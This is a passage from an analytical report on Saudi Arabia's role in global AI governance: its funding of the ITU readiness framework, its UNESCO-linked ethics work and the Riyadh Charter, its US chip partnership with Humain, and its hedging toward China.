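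Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases Saudi Efforts in Advancing the Global AI Readiness Measurement Framework* calls the framework the first globally recognised model of its kind. The article covers the project's fourth workshop, in Johannesburg in October 2025, where SDAIA's representative, Marwa Alfattani, spoke of joint programmes in several countries, which the article does not name. The claim to be first is doubtful, because UNESCO published its own method for assessing AI readiness in 2023 and the British consultancy Oxford Insights has ranked governments' AI readiness since 2017.

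ITU's *Are you AI ready?* (2024), which announced the launch, said the framework would help establish a global standard. The 2026 version is an interim report that has yet to be turned into standards, and it carries a disclaimer separating its authors' views from the ITU's. The ITU Secretary-General's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes AI readiness, one of more than 100 AI activities the ITU counted in 2025, as a "capacity-building toolkit".

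SDAIA's money influenced the ITU's agenda. The 2020 memorandum suggested a readiness framework, SDAIA paid for one, and the ITU now runs it as a continuing programme. Donors have some leverage because the ITU was asking for more funding for its AI work in 2026. Saudi influence over the framework's content is harder to see. Two of the 32 named contributors to the second version work for SDAIA, compared with four from a Chinese government research academy. One of the two, Fahad Albalawi, was also the Saudi nominee to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. Saudi Arabia was the only government thanked in the 2024 report, but the 2026 version also thanks China's industry ministry.

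The project has been useful to Saudi diplomacy in any case. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Announces its Candidacy to ITU Council's Membership* reports that a Saudi official cited it when the country announced its bid for a seat on the ITU's governing Council.

Training may be a more direct way to spread Saudi ideas about regulation. The telecoms regulator's academy has taught digital governance and public policy to more than 1,500 professionals from 190 countries, according to the ITU's partner page. What they did with the training at home is unknown.

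### AI proposals at the ITU

Member states decide the ITU's work on AI by adopting resolutions at its main conferences. They adopted one on AI standards at the 2024 standards assembly in New Delhi and another on AI and development at the 2025 development conference in Baku.

Egypt, not Saudi Arabia, took the lead in Baku. The Egyptian communications ministry proposed the resolution on AI, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*, and Egypt answered objections from other governments and regional groups until they reached consensus. The resolution directs the ITU's development arm to provide technical help and training, especially to developing countries. Egypt will also chair the ITU study group on digital transformation until 2029. The article reflects the Egyptian government's view, but it identifies a text, a sponsor and a result.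 There is no comparable public account of a Saudi proposal on AI.

Saudi Arabia helped prepare for the 2026 plenipotentiary conference, where member states set the ITU's priorities for the next four years. In August 2025 Riyadh hosted a meeting where Arab governments worked on common positions, as MEA Tech Watch's *Qatar Strengthens Role in ICT as CRA Participates in Arab Preparations* reports. The Saudi regulator organised it with the Arab League and the ITU.

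The conference took place in Doha in November 2026, with 179 member states. According to Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, the states agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and best practices, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. This is close to what the Arab Group asked for in New York, but most developing countries want the same things. Gibson does not attribute the outcome to any country or group.

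A Saudi contribution to technical standards would be even harder to trace. The ITU has more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress. Governments and companies submit proposals for them to study groups, whose working papers are mostly open only to members. The finished standards do not normally show who proposed what.

### The UNESCO centre and the ethics forum

In 2023, UNESCO's member states approved the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh as a "category 2" centre. Such centres work under UNESCO's auspices and support its programmes, but they are legally separate from it, and the host country normally covers most of the cost. The status gives ICAIRE a recognised name and a channel to UNESCO, but does not make its findings UNESCO policy.

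ICAIRE's results are difficult to judge, and no UNESCO standard or foreign law is publicly known to have come from its research. In *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* (Hassan, 2026), Jawaher Al-Oufaisan, the centre's adviser on international cooperation, presents the forum as proof of Saudi Arabia's standing in AI ethics. But UNESCO's choice of Riyadh mainly shows that Saudi Arabia was a willing and acceptable host.

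The fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence ran from 14 to 17 September 2026. Saudi Arabia hosted it through SDAIA, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026). Earlier forums took place in the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Thailand. The forum discusses how to apply the principles in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. Hassan (2026) reports in *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum* that Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, called on countries to turn shared principles into action.

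### The Riyadh Charter

Saudi Arabia has had more influence over the wording of the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, a set of ethical principles launched at the 2024 summit. SDAIA promotes it with the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental body based in Morocco. MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Partner to Implement Riyadh Charter on AI* reports that the two agreed to put the charter into practice in ICESCO's 53 member states through joint projects and training.

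The charter's seven principles are almost the same as those in SDAIA's AI ethics guidance for Saudi organisations, including pairings such as "privacy and security" and "social and environmental benefits". Each idea is common in AI ethics documents worldwide, but the match across the whole list suggests that the Saudi text was the model. The match is better evidence of Saudi influence than anything in the ITU project.

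Saudi Arabia's influence so far is limited to the text of the charter, which is voluntary. The agreement with ICESCO describes future work but reports no results, and no member state is publicly known to have written the charter into its law.

### The Internet Governance Forum and its critics

Riyadh hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024. At this annual meeting, governments, companies and civil society groups discuss internet policy, including AI, but do not make binding decisions. Rights groups objected to the location because the forum depends on people being able to speak freely.

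Amnesty International and other organisations called on the Saudi authorities to release people imprisoned for what they said online. Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, was among the best-known prisoners. In 2022 a Saudi appeal court sentenced her to 34 years in prison over Twitter posts supporting women's rights activists. Later rulings cut the sentence to four years, and she left prison in February 2025, two months after the forum.

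Saudi officials have long denied that the country holds political prisoners. The UN went ahead with the meeting. One argument for doing so is that a forum that met only in countries with good records on free speech would exclude much of the world. Another is that visiting critics can raise cases in front of the host's officials. The UN also normally requires host governments to grant participants legal immunity for what they say at its meetings.

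But that immunity would not have covered what a Saudi citizen had posted the year before or posted the week after. Foreign delegates could criticise the government and then leave the country, while Saudis who agreed with them had good reason to keep quiet.

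## Agreements with other governments, and how Riyadh describes its place between the US, China and the Global South

Saudi officials present their country as a link between the few states that build advanced AI and the many that worry about missing out on it. The communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, gave the fullest recent version of this account at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Saudi Arabia's agreements and chip purchases show a much closer tie to the United States than to China or the Global South (developing countries as a group).

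### The speech in Geneva

Alswaha led a delegation that included SDAIA's president and representatives of the Saudi Human Rights Commission (MCIT, *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue*, 2026). According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, he said in the speech that a limited number of countries hold advanced capabilities, AI data centres and the most powerful models, and that all states therefore shared a responsibility not to leave most of the world out. He said the kingdom was connecting West with East and North with South through its location, reliable digital infrastructure and leadership in energy. He also committed the kingdom to developing language models for the Arab and Islamic world.

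His premise is sound. The UN's Scientific Panel found that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The emphasis on access also suited the audience, since governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the meeting. Most other groups put safety first.

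Alswaha's boldest proposal was to make access to AI a human right. No UN treaty recognises such a right, or even a separate right to internet access. If governments took the idea seriously, most of the duties would fall on the states and companies that control chips and models. That would suit Saudi Arabia, which wants to buy chips and sell computing power. Okaz's account does not mention who would pay or how anyone would enforce the right. The proposal covers access to AI, but not protection from its misuse by a government or an employer. A month earlier, the Arab Group had asked the UN to take "cultural specificities" into account when dealing with that kind of protection.

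Alswaha said the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), which Saudi Arabia founded in 2020 with Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait and Pakistan, was helping to give more than a billion people access to the best AI capabilities. That is more than the organisation's whole population, which Ajel News' *Digital Cooperation Organization admits eight new member states in major expansion* puts at nearly 980 million people in 24 countries, including eight that still had to sign and ratify the charter. The billion therefore cannot be a count of people who have gained access through the DCO, and is best read as an ambition.

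So far the DCO's work on AI consists mainly of guidance. The Digital Cooperation Organization's *DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session* (2026) announces a guidebook that helps officials turn ethical principles into laws and strategies. The DCO also offers a tool for evaluating AI ethics and a readiness toolkit. Its secretary-general, Deemah AlYahya, said that more than half the world's nations "are not holding the pen" as others design the AI age. A guidebook could help a small ministry write a better law, but it does not give the ministry a say in how American or Chinese companies develop their models.

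### What Saudi Arabia has signed with other governments

The table lists intergovernmental agreements that name AI as a subject. Those with China and India are broad digital agreements that include AI among many other items, while the other two are specifically about AI.

| Date | Partner | Saudi signatory | Subject | Public text | Known results on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Members of the DCO | Saudi Arabia, as a member state | Using AI to benefit people and countries | Yes | The DCO drew on it for its 2026 guidebook |
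| December 2022 | China | Communications ministry | Digital economy, including AI and advanced computing | Summary only | None publicly known |
| August 2023 | India | Communications ministry | Digitisation and electronics manufacturing, including research on AI | Summary only | None publicly known |
| November 2025 | United States | Foreign minister | Chips, AI infrastructure, applications, skills and investment | Joint statement only | Chip exports approved the same day |

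The 2022 agreement with the DCO's members is the Riyadh AI Call for Action. All the members at the time signed it, including Nigeria, Pakistan and Rwanda, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*.

SDAIA usually represents Saudi Arabia at AI summits, but it signed neither the Chinese nor the American agreement. The communications and foreign ministries handle relationships involving infrastructure and security. SDAIA has its own memoranda with foreign bodies, and the cabinet often authorises it to negotiate more. These authorisations only permit it to start talks, and state media seldom report the outcome.

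Official meetings also tend to produce less than their headlines suggest. During the Global Dialogue, Alswaha met ministers from Qatar, Pakistan, Costa Rica and Barbados. MCIT's *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva* (2026) says the talks "explored prospects" for partnership in AI, infrastructure and training, and reports no agreement. Alghamdi met Germany's digital minister and officials from the World Bank and the International Labour Organization that week. Those meetings produced an invitation to Riyadh's ethics forum but no announced agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings*.

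### The American partnership

The agreement with the United States is the most consequential. The Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership on 19 November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). The White House had announced an AI memorandum of understanding the evening before. The memorandum gives Saudi Arabia access to American technology, according to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025), which cites the White House fact sheet. The memorandum and the partnership are probably the same agreement.

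The State Department says the US-Saudi AI partnership covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications and infrastructure, national capabilities and "high-value investments", according to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025). Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement* quotes the two ministers' joint statement as calling it a "long-term, comprehensive economic security partnership". Okaz reports that the statement also presents Saudi Arabia as a future regional and global hub for AI and cloud services. The security the two governments had in mind was mostly that of American technology, and these descriptions do not mention testing frontier models or sharing information about dangerous capabilities, which Saudi Arabia had discussed with the United States and others in Seoul.

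### Chips and their conditions

On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy advanced chips. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain, an AI company, in May 2025. Humain builds data centres and now also runs ALLaM, the Arabic model that began at SDAIA. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limits Humain to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and sets the same limit for G42, an Emirati company.

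Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). The approval therefore covered about 6 per cent of what the company wanted. Washington could release or withhold the rest depending on how Humain behaved.

The approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitors. The department has not published them. Such conditions usually aim to stop chips, or remote access to them, from reaching China, but the statement does not make this aim explicit. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the present mandate vague and recommends publishing the requirements and giving Gulf buyers a clear roadmap. Publication would also help outsiders judge how much Saudi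 Arabia conceded, since nobody outside the two governments and the company can currently say whether Humain accepted inspections, limits on its customers or a ban on Chinese equipment.

In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE much better terms. The Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for American AI chips, a status that neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel has, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). In the rule, BIS (2026) cites the UAE's commitment to effective export controls. G42 had also proposed a system to track where its American chips are and who uses them (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026). No comparable Saudi proposal is publicly known, which may partly explain the difference. The UAE had also lobbied for the change for years.

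Saudi Arabia's own progress in 2026 has been commercial. In October, Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity, with the first phase due by the end of the year and larger deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). By August, chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, were running in the country and serving customers there "and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

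Further exports depend on American politics. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, members of Congress renewed their push to add chip-control bills to the annual defence act. Hancock quotes two analysts who expect existing deals to survive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute notes that Humain's deals rest on agreements between governments, although he thinks Huang's departure removes some momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects Nvidia to honour its contracts but to pay more attention to checks on who uses the chips. If they are right, the danger for Riyadh is that Washington will not approve further exports.

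### Ties with China

SDAIA's best-known Chinese agreements are with companies and did not commit the Chinese government to anything. At the first Global AI Summit in October 2020, SDAIA signed memoranda with Huawei, mainly on Arabic-language AI and training Saudi AI specialists, and with Alibaba Cloud, on AI for cities. It also signed with the American company IBM at the same event.

The Saudi and Chinese governments signed a digital economy partnership in December 2022, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Riyadh. The partnership mentions AI, but no AI project under it is publicly known. It predates the American chip approvals and has no equivalent of the export licences in the American deal.

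Chinese models have reached Saudi Arabia more easily than Chinese hardware. In February 2025 the digital arm of Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, said it was running a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its data centre in Dammam. Aramco's venture fund, Prosperity7, had invested in another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, the year before. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so using one on Saudi servers requires no agreement with Beijing. Their use is therefore weak evidence of political alignment, though it gives Saudi companies an alternative if American models become expensive or unavailable.

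A clearer test came in July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier. It will be based in Shanghai and will promote cooperation and global governance, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders included Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Ameerudheen (2026), in *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*, reports that Oman was one of the founders. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of the month, including Iran, Sudan and Vietnam.

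Saudi Arabia is not publicly known to have joined. News reports of the first ceremony name only some of the founders, so they do not completely rule it out. But Chinese media would have had good reason to publicize a Saudi signature, and the Saudi Press Agency reports far smaller events.

Saudi Arabia also appears to have stayed outside Pax Silica, the main American-led group, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. In January 2026 its American organiser, Jacob Helberg, said talks on Saudi entry were in the "early stages" (The National, 2026). He also noted that the US and Saudi Arabia already had a substantial AI deal of their own, according to Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*. Ten more partners joined at a summit in June, bringing the total to 24, but Saudi Arabia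 did not. Qatar and the UAE were already members, and Bahrain signed the summit's joint statement.

### Connector, buyer or hedger

Alswaha's view of Saudi Arabia as a connector is close to how Brijesh Singh, the Wipro consultant, saw the neutral Gulf states after Bletchley. Saudi Arabia does have wide connections. It belongs to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence with many rich countries, helped found the DCO with poorer ones, and works with the ITU and UNESCO. But there is no public example of it getting American and Chinese officials to agree on AI, or of either power accepting a text because Riyadh had brokered it. Kazakhstan has a better formal claim to be a connector, since it joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

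The Middle East Institute's analysis treats the Gulf mainly as a place where the United States can expand its computing power to outbuild China. On this reading, Saudi Arabia is a US-aligned buyer of compute. The hardware evidence strongly supports this view. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Humain's main technology partners as Nvidia, AWS, Qualcomm, AMD, Cisco, Microsoft, Adobe and xAI, all of them American. According to Al-Kinani's *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* (2026), Alswaha met leaders from OpenAI and Dell in Silicon Valley two months after his Geneva speech.

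Saudi Arabia is a host as well as a buyer, supplying land, power and capital for other companies' computing. Humain's October plan reserves 50 of its 84 megawatts for an American customer, and Elon Musk's xAI plans a 500-megawatt data centre in the country with Humain. Hosting American companies gives Riyadh some leverage, because they would also lose if Washington cut off the chips.

The third reading comes from Jonathan Fulton, a political scientist who studies China's relations with the Gulf. In 2020 he described the Gulf monarchies as hedging under an American umbrella, building ties with China while relying on the United States for security. He was writing about foreign policy in general, but the idea applies fairly well to AI. Saudi Arabia runs Chinese models on some servers, has a digital agreement with Beijing and has joined neither power's new group. Its abstentions on military AI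 in 2025 matched neither the American vote nor the Chinese one.

Even so, Saudi Arabia depends more on the United States than on China for AI. A Saudi company can replace a Chinese model in weeks, but a data centre built around Nvidia chips depends on American licences and suppliers for years. In 2024 the head of Alat, a state-owned electronics company, said the company would give up its Chinese partnerships if the United States asked. It is also unclear whether Saudi Arabia chose to stay out of Pax Silica, since Helberg did not say whether Washington planned to invite the kingdom.

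The record therefore best fits a view of Saudi Arabia as a US-aligned buyer and host, with some hedging towards China that commits it to little. The view of Saudi Arabia as a connector fits its diplomacy better than its infrastructure. There would be good reason to revise this judgement if Saudi Arabia joined WAICO, bought Chinese AI chips in quantity, or agreed to give poorer countries a fixed share of its computing power.

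### What has reached developing countries

Developing countries have received guidance, training and invitations. They can use the DCO's guidebook and tools, the ITU readiness framework that SDAIA helped fund, and the principles of the Riyadh Charter. These are somewhat useful to governments with few specialists, but UNESCO and others offer similar material for free.

Compute is much scarcer, and the Arab Group asked for access to it at the UN. No developing country is publicly known to have received free or subsidised compute from Saudi Arabia, though the kingdom may yet become a useful supplier. DataVolt, a Saudi company, is building a $1 billion data centre at NEOM, the new development on the Red Sea, and wants to export compute from it, according to *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026). Buyers in East Africa or South Asia might welcome a large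 supplier nearby, particularly if cheap Saudi energy lowered the price.

But a commercial export business sells to whoever pays most, so universities and health ministries in poor countries would be bidding against American AI companies. American conditions could also limit which foreign customers Humain may serve. Alswaha's right of access would require a solution to both problems, such as reserved capacity at a fixed price, and Riyadh has not publicly offered one.
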